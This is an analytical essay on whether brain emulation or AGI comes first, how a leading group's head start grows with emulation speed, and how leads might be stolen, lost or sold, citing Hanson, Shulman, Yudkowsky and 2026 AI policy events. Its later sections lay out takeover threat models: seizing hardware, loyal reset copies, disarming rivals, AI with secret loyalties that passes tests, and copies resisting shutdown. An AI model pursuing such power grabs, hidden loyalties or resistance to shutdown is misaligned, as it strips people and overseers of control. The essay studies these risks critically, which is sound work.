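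AGI might not be enough to make emulation follow quickly. A system that only matched human researchers could still need years to solve problems that the memo predicts superintelligent AI would solve almost at once. On the other hand, according to the memo, accurate simulations of molecules could replace many of the experiments with live neurons, though at least one batch of real neurons would still be needed to check the results.

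The memo's rough estimate is that if AGI were 20 years away, all the emulation research done before then would shorten the work remaining after AGI by only about three months. Most of that saving would have to come from understanding how neurons change, which few people now study for this purpose and which AI could probably work out faster.

### What remains of the two questions

If AGI arrives first, nobody needs emulated researchers to build it. The first question then becomes how soon emulation would follow AGI. The memo's estimate is a year or more.

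If AGI arrived first, the question of what the first group with emulations would do with its lead would largely become a question of what AGI's owner would do. That owner would probably also be the first to have emulations, since its AI would do most of the remaining research. But it would have little reason to use them as ordinary researchers. By the memo's estimate, the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Future models may need more hardware, but its estimate is still a couple of hundred copies on the hardware for one emulation. Emulations would be useful mainly where the owner wanted a particular person's judgement or values.

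Emulation could still come first if governments halted AI development for long enough. The length needed depends on how good AI is when the halt begins. If AI can do most of the work on emulation by then, a year or two might be enough. If the halt began with AI at its present level, it would have to last until at least the late 2040s on Schons's dates, although today's AI tools might shorten that somewhat.

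A long halt is much harder to sustain than a short one. If a halt has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 95% chance of lasting one year but only about a one-in-three chance of lasting the 22 years until 2048. If the risk is 10% a year, the chance of reaching 2048 falls to one in ten.

The memo's author puts the chance of a world where emulations are useful and countries agree to such a halt at 1%. This is a rough estimate, made by multiplying two guesses of 10%.

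Spillover would also matter more during a halt than it does now. With the AI companies stopped, emulation research could become a main source of new ideas for building intelligent machines. Small groups could test some of those ideas on ordinary computers, where inspectors would have trouble detecting the work. One commenter on the 2026 essay thought governments should fund emulation once they had banned work on AGI. The essay's author replied that "WBE research is AGI research", so a government that funded it would weaken its own ban.

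## How a head start grows with speed, and how it can be lost

Suppose emulation does arrive before AGI, perhaps during a long halt in AI development. The first group then has a lead, and the faster its emulations run, the more work it can fit into that lead. In their 2011 talk, Salamon and Shulman turned a four-year lead into four thousand subjective years. Other cases follow by the same multiplication:

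| Lead in calendar time | Subjective time at a speed-up of 5 | Subjective time at a speed-up of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 20 years | 4,000 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 1,000 years |
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 500 years |
| 1 month | 5 months | 83 years |

At a speed-up of 5, about the most that GPUs allow, a six-month lead gives each emulated researcher 2.5 years of subjective time, which is less than a typical doctorate takes. The same lead gives each researcher 500 years at a speed-up of 1,000.

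Bostrom also expected emulation to extend the front-runner's lead, but speed multiplies a head start only under certain conditions. One condition, which Salamon mentioned in the talk, is having a lot of hardware. Plentiful hardware also helps rivals, though. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought it would make the competition more even and give small projects a better chance.

The leader's work also can't depend on slow experiments. A six-month lead has room for only two 90-day training runs in sequence, however fast the researchers think. If AGI needs four, the lead will be over before the leader finishes. The remaining conditions are that the rival has no fast emulations of its own and that nobody steals the leader's.

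### When the rival has emulations too

Faster emulations don't by themselves lengthen a lead in calendar time. If a rival gets equally fast emulations six months later, and both groups work equally well, the rival will reach every milestone six months after the leader does.

Suppose a project takes W subjective years of thinking and no experiments. The leader runs at a speed-up of s, and the rival starts L years later at a speed-up of r. The rival then finishes behind the leader by

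L + W(1/r − 1/s)

For a project of 100 subjective years, a leader with a speed-up of 1,000 finishes in about five weeks. With a six-month lead, the outcome depends on the rival's emulations as follows:

| Rival's speed-up | Rival finishes after | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (human researchers only) | 100 years | about 100 years |
| 5 | 20.5 years | 20.4 years |
| 100 | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |
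| 1,000 | 7 months | 6 months |

Having fewer copies delays a rival in much the same way as having slower ones. If a hundred times as many researchers do only ten times as much useful work, a rival with a hundredth as many emulations, running at the same speed, would also take about a year and a half.

Even the equally fast rival in the last row loses, because the leader finishes months before the rival starts. This happens whenever the project needs fewer than s × L subjective years, which is 500 in this example. If both groups run at a speed-up of 5, the limit is 2.5 years. The leader has then done a fortieth of the project when the rival's emulations start, and has almost 20 calendar years left in which it could make a mistake, lose funding or suffer a theft. It could stay ahead by making its emulations cheaper or faster, but the rival would be trying to do the same.

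### Hanson's case for small leads

In his 2008 scenario, Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. When one succeeded, even if its emulation was very expensive, its competitors would attract enormous investment. Hanson couldn't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals could copy the successful approach without much retooling. He therefore thought the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead.

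A group could succeed alone even if it had many competitors. If 50 groups each have an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, but only a 9% chance that two or more do. A successful group would therefore usually be alone at first, and how long it stayed alone would depend on how quickly others could copy it.

Hanson also thought the first group to emulate a person might not be the first to do it cheaply. Getting an emulation to work at all takes a few key insights about fidelity, while making it cheap takes thousands of small improvements and good relations with suppliers and regulators, and the same group may not be best at both. This is a good reason not to assume that the first project to demonstrate an emulation will keep its lead, though it is a weaker one once a group has emulations cheap enough to work on the improvements themselves.

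Hanson also expected leaks based on history. He thought humans gained their vast lead over other animals mainly because innovations were hard to pass between species. Farmers and industrialists could learn from each other, so their leads were far smaller. In the debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman replied that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, citing Google and the investment firm Renaissance. Armies have kept secrets for much longer when the people involved supported the cause. The Manhattan Project had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with Communism, but it kept them better from the Nazis. Hanson answered that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more to each other than humans ever did to chimpanzees, not that secrets are impossible to keep.

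The United States still kept its four-year lead in nuclear weapons despite serious espionage, so leaks need not reduce a lead to nothing.

Much of this disagreement is about speed. A year is a short lead for an ordinary company, but emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans would experience a thousand years in that time. In Hanson's later book, the whole era of emulations lasts a year or two, so a group with a year's lead could have much of that era to itself. In his 2008 scenario, however, the leader's emulations would be too expensive to be of much use for part of that year.

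High speed also lets the group do more work before a secret gets out. At a speed-up of 1,000, emulated engineers can work for 250 subjective years during three calendar months of secrecy. But they also have those 250 years in which to become disillusioned, and a disillusioned engineer might leak the secret. The group could isolate its emulations or restart them from earlier copies, though a restarted engineer would forget everything learned since the copy was made. An emulation on the group's own computers can't take a job with a rival, as a human employee can.

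Yudkowsky pointed out that willingness to share depends on what coming second is worth. Engelbart had little reason to hide the mouse from fellow scientists. Groups that think they are racing for a single prize would be much more secretive, and a government might see emulation as such a prize.

### Stealing a trained worker

A stolen emulation is easier to use than a stolen jet engine design, which requires engineers who can understand it. The emulation is itself an engineer with all the project's knowledge up to the day of the theft, and the thief can copy it. The thief also does not have to scan a brain.

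An emulation would be hard to steal at 2,000 terabytes, the 2026 memo's central estimate of its size. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 18 days, and storing it would take a hundred 20-terabyte hard drives. The thief would then need about 20,000 chips to run one copy at the memo's top speed, so the likely thieves are governments and very large companies. But if the leader distilled an emulation to fit on one 80-gigabyte chip, sending it would take about a minute and almost anyone could run it. Any reduction in the hardware an emulation needs that lets the leader run more copies also makes a copy easier to steal and more useful to the thief.

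IEET's 2012 commentary *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* discusses the danger from the emulated person's point of view. Its author wanted any copy of himself to have strong encryption, a location-finder and a way to erase itself if stolen. Encryption works well for a stored copy, but a running emulation is harder to protect because the processors have to be able to read it. A stolen emulation might refuse to work, but the thief could restart it and try different threats or promises until one succeeded.

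In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that publishing emulation technology appears to make it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but that openness may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favoured open research and free software. A group that followed this advice would give up most of its technical lead and be ahead only in hardware and in the people it had scanned.

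Recent evidence makes it harder to assume that computers will be secure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result involving GLM-5.3, a Chinese AI model that anyone can download. The model used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to write working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A data centre cut off from the internet is a much harder target than a browser, but a group that sold its emulations' work online, as Shulman suggested, could not cut itself off completely.

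The group also could not undo a theft. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that a developer who releases an open-weight AI model, whose parameters anyone can download, permanently loses the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model. A stolen emulation would present the same problem, and the copy would also be a person.

### Miller's race

James Miller doubted that emulation would take anyone by surprise. In "Billion Dollar Bots", his contribution to the 2008 debate, the first emulation is slow and very expensive, but everyone knows that computing gets cheaper, so they can see that cheap emulations will eventually remake society.

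Miller's figures imply a long warning. If running an emulation for a thousand hours at a tenth of human speed costs $300 million, an hour's worth of human thinking costs $3 million. That has to fall 15,000-fold to compete with an engineer who costs $200 an hour. If hardware improves tenfold every five years or so, as Sandberg and Bostrom estimated, this takes about 20 years. If better software cuts the cost a thousandfold, which Hanson's "several orders of magnitude" could mean, hardware only has to cut it another 15-fold, which takes about six years.

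Miller expected governments to spend trillions of dollars during those years on their own Manhattan Projects, and worried that the American and Chinese militaries would fall into a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone slow down and take care, but each would be better off rushing, no matter what the other did. Miller hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try to compete and the Americans could go slowly, but he thought China's economic growth made this unlikely.

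Hanson objected that Miller, like Shulman and Yudkowsky, assumed people would see themselves as fighting a total war. If governments treated emulation as an ordinary technology that lowers costs, there need not be a race. That is possible, but any government would find it difficult to treat emulation as ordinary when it could give an army millions of skilled workers.

A race would affect the size of the lead in two opposite ways. Hanson wrote that the best competitor is less far ahead of the second best when there are more competitors, but that results vary more when competitors work longer or spend more before anyone compares them. A long, expensive and secret race between two governments could therefore end with one of them well ahead.

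Miller's warning also depends on computing power being the last obstacle. If scanning or modelling comes last instead, the first working emulation could be affordable from the start, and rivals might learn about it only after it had begun to copy itself into a workforce. Even with a long warning, outsiders could misjudge when emulations would become affordable. They might know that emulations cost $3 million an hour last year but not that a secret project has just cut the cost a thousandfold.

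### How long leads in AI have lasted

AI offers the best current evidence on how long a group can stay ahead in a fast-moving, expensive technology that others badly want. Since 2025, the best Chinese models and the best open-weight models have mostly been three to ten months behind the best closed American ones.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures the gap by giving many models the same tests and finding which earlier American model matches the newest Chinese one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) did the same for a later model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concentrates on hacking skills, and Epoch AI has measured both hacking and general ability:

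| Source | What it compared with the best closed models | When | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability | October 2025 | about 3 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | May 2026 | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability | May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | July 2026 | about 6 |
| AISI | Open-weight models, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
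| AISI | Open-weight models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model seemed only about two months behind, while CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. The model scored 90% on a public set of science questions, close to the 96% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on a private programming test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That is one reason for caution about reports like China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which puts the difference in performance at around 3%. Another is that a small difference in scores can correspond to many months of progress.

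Imitation may explain part of the unevenness. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Distillation means training on a stronger model's answers, and it can transfer some skills much better than others. A rival could try training on work it bought from the leader's emulations, without stealing an emulation.

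These gaps are probably longer than the leader's lead over its nearest rival, since that rival is usually another American company. In Epoch AI's index of general ability, the gap between open and closed models averaged four months, or 8 points. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156, and GPT-5.5, released a week later, scored 158. At the same rate, that 2-point difference is about a month, and the margins of error are large enough that the true order could be reversed. But these comparisons use public releases, so they miss any lead a company has in unreleased models.

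If emulation projects were as close together as the leading American AI companies, the first would have a lead of about a month. That is 83 subjective years at a speed-up of 1,000, but only five months at a speed-up of 5. An eight-month lead, which is CAISI's estimate of the American lead over China, would give it 667 subjective years at the higher speed-up and a little over three at the lower.

So far, AI's help with AI research has not produced a runaway leader. One likely reason is that companies a few months behind have AI assistants that are only a few months worse, much like the rival whose emulations are slightly slower. Falling behind in emulation could be harder to recover from, because a rival with no emulation at all gets none of this help. It would also have to scan a brain, which would take two to four months even with tens of thousands of microscopes, according to the 2026 memo.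 A rival could avoid that delay if it already had a good scan when the leader succeeded, or if it stole one.

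## Taking over computing power and keeping a monopoly

A group afraid of losing its lead could try to stop its rivals from ever catching up. In 2008, Hanson doubted that the first project could get far enough ahead to take over the world. He thought a leading nation might at most dominate the world as Britain once did. In the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Carl Shulman replied with two ways a leader could go much further.

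In one scenario, a private group copies skilled people who share its ideology. The copies buy up much of the world's computing hardware, make emulation about ten times as efficient, and use their wealth to lobby and make deals with governments. In the other, a national government develops emulation in a new Manhattan Project, puts copies in charge of its security, and then extends its control to the rest of the world. It becomes a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making power that no rival can effectively oppose.

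### The steps and what they assume

| Step | What the group does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whom to copy | Scans a few able, skilled and loyal people | Such people agree, and tests can detect false loyalty |
| Acquire hardware | Gets a large share of the computers in one or more countries | Emulations run well on existing machines |
| Multiply the workforce | Fills the machines with copies | Each copy needs little hardware |
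| Improve the technology | Sets the copies to work on better emulations | Large gains remain, and more researchers find them sooner |
| Secure the state | Gives copies control of weapons and surveillance | Machines can replace most soldiers and police |
| Stop rivals | Disarms other countries or blocks their projects | It can do so in time and without a nuclear war |
| Stay in power | Keeps the copies' aims fixed | The copies neither split nor drift |

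If each of the seven steps had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would have a 21% chance. The real chances would vary from step to step, because a group with millions of loyal copies would find the later steps easier.

The hardware of 2026 is far too limited to multiply the workforce with emulations. In Shulman's scenario, a national project has "billions of person-years" of skilled labour and builds new infrastructure within days. By the 2026 memo's figures, all the AI chips in the world could run 2,000 emulations at five times human speed, and these would need 100,000 years to do a billion person-years of work. If each emulation needed a thousandth of the computing power, the same work would still take a century. Shulman was thinking of later hardware, though. His 2010 paper on emulation cites estimates that the technology might be feasible by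 the middle of the century.

Rulers today depend on other people, so a coup or crackdown can fail if enough soldiers and officials refuse to take part. In Shulman's scenario, the ruler no longer needs their cooperation, because some copies control military robots and automated vehicles while others monitor the population. In the 2010 paper, Shulman imagined as many of these copies as there are other residents. For the United States, that would take about 340 million chips even if each emulation fitted on one, but the memo projects a world total of only 40 million. A government could use far fewer copies if ordinary software handled routine surveillance.

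The largest gap in the argument is the step from a secure state to a singleton. Shulman wrote that a foreign attack on the leading state would mean nuclear war, as it would today. But nuclear weapons also protect the other countries, and he did not explain how the leading state would overcome that deterrent.

His 2010 paper gives one reason the leader might not be deterred. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy a rival completely, but the rival's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would see this as a disaster. Copies who were willing to die for their group might see it as an ordinary loss, because the survivors could replace the dead once they had built new computers. This assumes that the copies make the decision, that enough factories and power stations survive, and that nobody in charge cares about the country's human population.

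### Where the hardware would come from

*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* describes four ways the project could get hardware. A government that backs the project could assign it a large part of the country's server farms. If a company has the technology, a government could seize it under national security law and then do the same. A company left alone could sell its emulations' work and rent computers with the proceeds. Or the project could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control server farms, and use promises or threats to get their cooperation.

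AI computing power is now concentrated in a few places, which makes some of these sources much larger than others. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, but if the same shares hold for the 40 million that the memo projects, the sources compare roughly as follows:

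| Source | Chips | Copies at 20,000 chips each | Copies at 20 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government takes half the chips in the country | 15 million | 750 | 750,000 |
| The Chinese government does the same | 3 million | 150 | 150,000 |
| A company rents $7 billion worth a year | 400,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Backers lend one very large data centre | 100,000 | 5 | 5,000 |

A government could get by far the most hardware, but only two governments have a large supply within their borders. Even they would have to take most of it from companies, which owned about 80% of the computing performance in Epoch AI's survey. Those companies use their chips to train and run AI, so the government would also lose much of that work. At 20,000 chips per emulation, it would get only 750 emulations, far too few to take over a country.

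A company would struggle to buy control of the computing market with its earnings. Renting half the world's AI chips would cost $350 billion a year at the memo's price. That is more than the world spends on recorded music and video games combined, two of the products Shulman suggested emulations could sell anonymously. Rents would also rise as the company rented more, and the chips' owners would want to know who was renting so many. A company might still gain this much computing power gradually, but probably not in secret.

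A handful of chief executives now control most of the largest data centres, which makes it easier to find backers. But these executives run AI companies of their own, so they would probably want to own the project instead of lending it machines, and one of their companies might well develop emulation first.

### Whether a government would leave the leader alone

Shulman thought that any American or Chinese president who understood emulation would very probably nationalise a company that was about to release it. Cheap emulations would push wages below what people need to live on and upset the military balance. In a democracy, the government would have to either deny the vote to a new majority of emulated people or hand political power to them. Shulman thought a government was less likely to allow this than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles.

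Hanson replied that emulation is nothing like nuclear weapons, which are good only for war. Companies and countries would adopt emulation because it was profitable.

The US government's treatment of AI companies in 2026 gives some evidence about which of them is right. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes an administration that had made opposing AI regulation central to its agenda but ended up intervening company by company, without clear rules. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, then design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was covered.

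Ten days later, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using the company's new model, Claude Fable 5. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this restriction shouldn't become the long-term default.

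Think tanks on different sides of American politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system that companies couldn't refuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only" and said the administration had reportedly finalised it in early August without publishing it. In October, Conner wrote that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

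These events support Shulman's view that a government would intervene, since even one that disliked regulation did so within days over AI models much less disruptive than cheap emulations would be. They are weaker evidence for nationalisation, because the government controlled who could use the models but did not take over the companies, their staff or their chips.

Controls on releases would also do little about a group that kept its emulations to itself, because it would have no reason to apply for permission. Even a government that acted quickly might be too slow. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, which is about three subjective months for emulations running at 5 times human speed, but 52 years at 1,000 times.

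Nationalisation would change who benefits from the lead but wouldn't necessarily make a takeover less likely. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the action against Anthropic had less to do with the model than with a feud over safeguards on the military use of Claude. If a government seized emulation for similar reasons, it might want workers loyal to its leaders. The company's existing emulations could refuse to cooperate, and scanning new people would take months by the memo's estimate, using up some of the lead.

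### Whether copies would stay united

Every version of the takeover needs copies who keep the same goals. Hanson expected most projects to choose people who stayed sane as emulations and could earn high wages. Such people were unlikely to be especially loyal, and copying them wouldn't change that. Hanson pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

Shulman answered that even a chief executive who cared only about profit would earn more from emulations who acted as a cartel. The executive could copy close friends and relatives, then test whether their friendship had survived. The copies would also have a strong reason to stay together if they believed the alternative was ruthless competition among emulations. They could settle disagreements by voting and force the losers to accept the result.

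His 2010 paper also explains how to build one of its self-sacrificing "superorganisms". An operator saves a promising emulation, puts copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspects the software directly. The operator then copies the version that passes to create a large workforce. After a short time, before experience can change a copy's loyalties, the operator deletes it and starts a fresh one from the same file.

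Many people would refuse to live like that, but the group needs only a few who would accept. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who thinks this way might see deletion as losing a day's memories. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

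In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that species and human organisations achieve strong loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. A team can share its values more easily than a nation can. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly, and values may be hard to keep identical if different parts of an organisation have to adapt to different conditions. Hanson thought property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits more easily. He thought Shulman had shown, at most, that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's.

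Hanson's best objection is that short-lived copies would be poor innovators. If an operator deletes each copy after a subjective month, no copy can spend years on a hard problem. Copies that adapt to different tasks also learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they learn into one mind. The group would then have to choose between a generalist who was worse at every job and many specialists whose values might diverge.

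Frequent restarts would therefore work better for police than for researchers. Police can do the same job every day with the same knowledge, but the researchers who improve the technology need to remember what they discover. Shulman's answer was to let some copies learn and have earlier versions check whether their values had changed. That could work for a while, but eventually the earlier versions would be judging copies that had studied for decades longer and knew exactly how the tests worked.

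Copying also changes how disloyalty is distributed among workers. Suppose one in a hundred people who pass screening is disloyal. A million separately recruited workers would include about 10,000 disloyal people, some of whom would almost certainly leak secrets. With a million copies of one person, there is a 99% chance that they all start out loyal and a 1% chance that they all start out disloyal. A group that copied several people would be less likely to have an entirely disloyal workforce, but more likely to have at least one disloyal faction.

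Successful control would bring the risk of a lasting dictatorship. Salamon and Shulman counted totalitarianism among the stable states the world could end up in, and joked that Big Brother could reset people to keep their goals fixed. A dictatorship that depends on human officials may weaken when they lose faith or when a leader dies, but one that could restart the same loyal emulated officials every morning might never weaken in that way. Salamon and Shulman also acknowledged in their talk that moral objections might prevent anyone from building such a system.

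### Rebellion and hidden damage

Copies might turn on their owners even if nobody planned a takeover. Shulman gives the example of a server farm with millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all expert in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, can do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so the owner is about to shut them down. They are skilled, numerous and closely united, and other emulations who expect to be shut down too might help them resist.

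Shulman used this example to pose a dilemma for Hanson. In Hanson's competitive world, human investors can keep their wealth only if emulations accept such evictions. If owners can't make emulations that obedient, the owners are likely to lose their property to them. If they can, somebody could use equally obedient emulations to take over the world.

Hanson's 2010 reply partly avoids this. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy will live only as long as it can pay for its own upkeep. Accepting that bargain takes much less devotion than fighting for a superorganism, so owners might have enough control to run a market but not to carry out a conquest. Still, the copy who later faces deletion isn't the emulation who made the agreement. With millions of copies in that position, the owners would need reliable enforcement, and the emulations who ran it would have the same interests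 as the ones they were deleting.

A fault in the emulation itself could be harder to notice than open rebellion. Yudkowsky imagined copies who seemed nice at first but all slowly went insane in the same way. Shulman expected most experimental changes to an emulation's software to impair it or make it mentally ill. Returning to an earlier version would undo damage from experience or a recent change, but not a fault already in the saved file. Earlier versions would also do much of the testing, and they might miss the fault because they share it.

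Competition would make such damage more likely. If a change raised productivity but carried some risk of insanity or altered values, a group that refused it could lose its market to one that accepted it. Unlike a group still racing for a monopoly, a group that had secured one could wait and test changes first. This is one of the better arguments for having a monopoly.

### The dispute over total war

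A week after objecting that Shulman and the others assumed a total war, Hanson developed the point in his post "Total Tech Wars", also in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. In a total war, each side believes that the other wants complete victory and that any gain for one is a loss for the other. Neither will trade, share technology or tolerate much disagreement at home. Hanson called the belief in total war self-fulfilling, because one substantial group that holds it can force everyone else to fight.

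Most conflicts take place within a system of peace and property, where winners rarely use their gains to hurt the losers. Any big technology can still look like a war to somebody, because some people gain more from it than others. Hanson thought governments tend to overestimate the advantage of being first, and pointed to a "vast graveyard" of wasteful projects meant to win technological races. Anyone who expected emulation to be different needed to explain why, and careless talk about winning could itself start the fight.

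Yudkowsky agreed that expectations can matter, but only under certain conditions. He described three possibilities:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if the participants keep their technology to themselves.
- Progress is steeper. A participant can pull far ahead if nobody shares, but sharing keeps everyone close together.
- Progress comes in sudden jumps. Even if everyone shares, one participant can make a discovery that gives it the option of taking over before the others can respond.

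Expectations decide the outcome only in the middle case. Yudkowsky thought designed AI belonged in the last case, but did not say where emulation belonged. Its place depends on how fast emulations run and how much they cost. If they run at five times human speed and cost $40,000 an hour, progress would probably be smooth. If a million researchers could make emulation ten times as efficient in eight days, and then do it again, the leader could be far ahead before anyone agreed to share anything.

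Hanson conceded that if a late breakthrough in modelling made one group enormously rich, and the group believed it was in a total war, it might turn its wealth into overwhelming military power. His main point still holds, because we can't predict what a group will do from its wealth alone, and the leading group would need a reason to prefer conquest to trade.

### When trade no longer protects people

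Hanson thought that self-interest would restrain a powerful leader, as it has restrained powerful people before. A ruler who kills or robs people loses the chance to trade with or tax them. Shulman replied that this reason no longer applies when people's labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive.

In ordinary trade theory, people who are worse at every task can still gain by specialising in whatever they are least bad at, but the theory doesn't guarantee that their wage will buy enough food. If an emulation did an hour of equally good work for 10 cents, a person competing with it could earn about $200 for working 2,000 hours a year. A ruler who cared only about profit might prefer to use that person's land and energy for more computers.

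People could still live on what they own, and Hanson expected human investors to become very rich. Shulman doubted that wealth would protect a group that had lost its military and political power. He pointed out that most genocides of the past century had involved the murder and robbery of a minority that was richer than average. Competing emulations would also be desperate for hardware, giving them a reason to seize the investors' property.

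Altruism would remain, and Shulman did not predict that a leader would try to exterminate everyone. He expected most groups to plan at first only to disarm others and consolidate their own power, and to kill only where they thought it necessary to stop someone else from getting the same technology. But a group's good intentions could change over time. If a secure elite could either share the future with everyone or keep a million times more for each of its members, Shulman would not be surprised if it chose to keep more.

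This argument applies only once emulation is very cheap. At the memo's prices, human labour would be much cheaper than emulated labour, and an owner of emulations would need human workers, suppliers and customers. A leading group planning for cheap emulation could still try to seize power earlier, while it had the chance.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar argument about designed AI. It argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Heads of government or military leaders could use AI systems that obey only their orders to replace people who might refuse them. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that pass every test before an army adopts them. Or a few people could keep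 the most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

Emulations could fill all of these roles, and the report's proposed safeguards would apply to them too. The report recommends checking systems for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the best ones, and buying AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. For emulations, this would mean no army or police force consisted only of copies of one person or of people one leader had chosen.

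One commenter on the report argued that a human coup would make it much easier for AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and they couldn't easily use people to control it. A group that relied on fast emulations would run a similar risk, though it would be trusting minds with familiar human motives.

A leader who copied only himself would still face the problem, because the copies would share his ambition and each would have as good a claim to command as the others. He would depend on them to stay willing to take his orders, even though at a speed-up of 1,000 they would live through almost three years for each day of his.

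### Shulman's preferred alternative

Shulman did not want anyone to carry out this plan. He thought an arms race over a technology with a single winner could end safely only if countries coordinated, for example through treaties backed by inspection, or if everyone could trust the leading developer's motives. He preferred coordination, and argued that governments should develop and use emulation openly because states that can safely disarm all others tend to do so.

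His 2010 paper suggests that emulations could make such treaties easier to enforce. Suppose two countries distrust each other, and each has emulated officials whose loyalty it has tested. Copies of officials from both sides form joint teams that inspect laboratories and computers in both countries. Each member can independently raise an alarm, but only through short public messages that leave no room for hidden codes. After an inspection, the operators return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they can't pass on any military secrets they saw.

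This works only if both countries have trustworthy emulations, so it can't restrain a leader who has the only ones until that leader shares the technology. A treaty made before then would have to rely on human inspectors, who could do a fair job while each emulation needed 20,000 chips and a large supply of electricity. If engineers later got an emulation to run on a single chip, someone could hide a forbidden project in almost any data centre.

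## Selling or releasing the technology

A group with a lead could also make money from it, or give the technology away. It could sell the work its emulations do, sell the emulations themselves, or publish the method for making them. People often call all of these "release", but they give away very different things:

| What the group does | What outsiders get | What the group keeps | Whether it can change its mind |
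|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the emulations' work | Finished products and services | The software, and the right to refuse a job | Yes, by ending the service |
| Sells or licenses emulations | Trained workers they can copy | The scanning and modelling method, for a while | Only if every customer complies |
| Publishes the method | The means to emulate anyone | Its hardware and the people it has already scanned | No |

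A group gives away the least technology if it sells its emulations' work rather than the emulations themselves. In the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Shulman imagined emulations earning money through products and phone conversations while their software stayed on the project's machines. Rivals could still study what they bought, but they would not have an emulation to copy.

A customer who runs an emulation on their own computers has a copy of it. A contract can forbid further copying but may be hard to enforce. Hanson's 1994 essay in Extropy, "If Uploads Come First", warns that an emulation who loses a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves. Some emulations might therefore insist on a physical body with a skull that destroys its contents if anyone opens it. The group could instead require every licensed emulation to stay on the group's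 machines, but then it would be selling work again.

Publishing the method would at first help rivals less than giving them an emulation, because they would still need thousands of microscopes and several months to scan somebody. In the long run it would help them much more, because they could emulate anyone they liked. Carboncopies, a group that studies emulation, expects the early stages of the process to be open source anyway. It also argues that anyone planning mass violence with emulations would be easy to detect by their power consumption and hardware purchases. That is plausible while one emulation needs 20,000 chips, but not if it needs only a few.

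### The case for selling early

Hanson expected a project to start selling emulations once one cost much less than the wage of a worker in some profession whose members were available to scan. Exclusive rights to an emulation cheaper than most human workers would be worth many trillions of dollars. Selling might cause more leaks, but he thought the revenue would be too large to refuse, especially for investors who had already paid for years of losses.

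Approval and adoption could take months or years, so a group has reason to start early. Suppose a group is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, and regulators take nine months to approve emulated workers. If the group applies at once, it can sell for three months without competition. If it first spends three months improving its emulations, it reaches the market at the same time as a rival that wins approval quickly.

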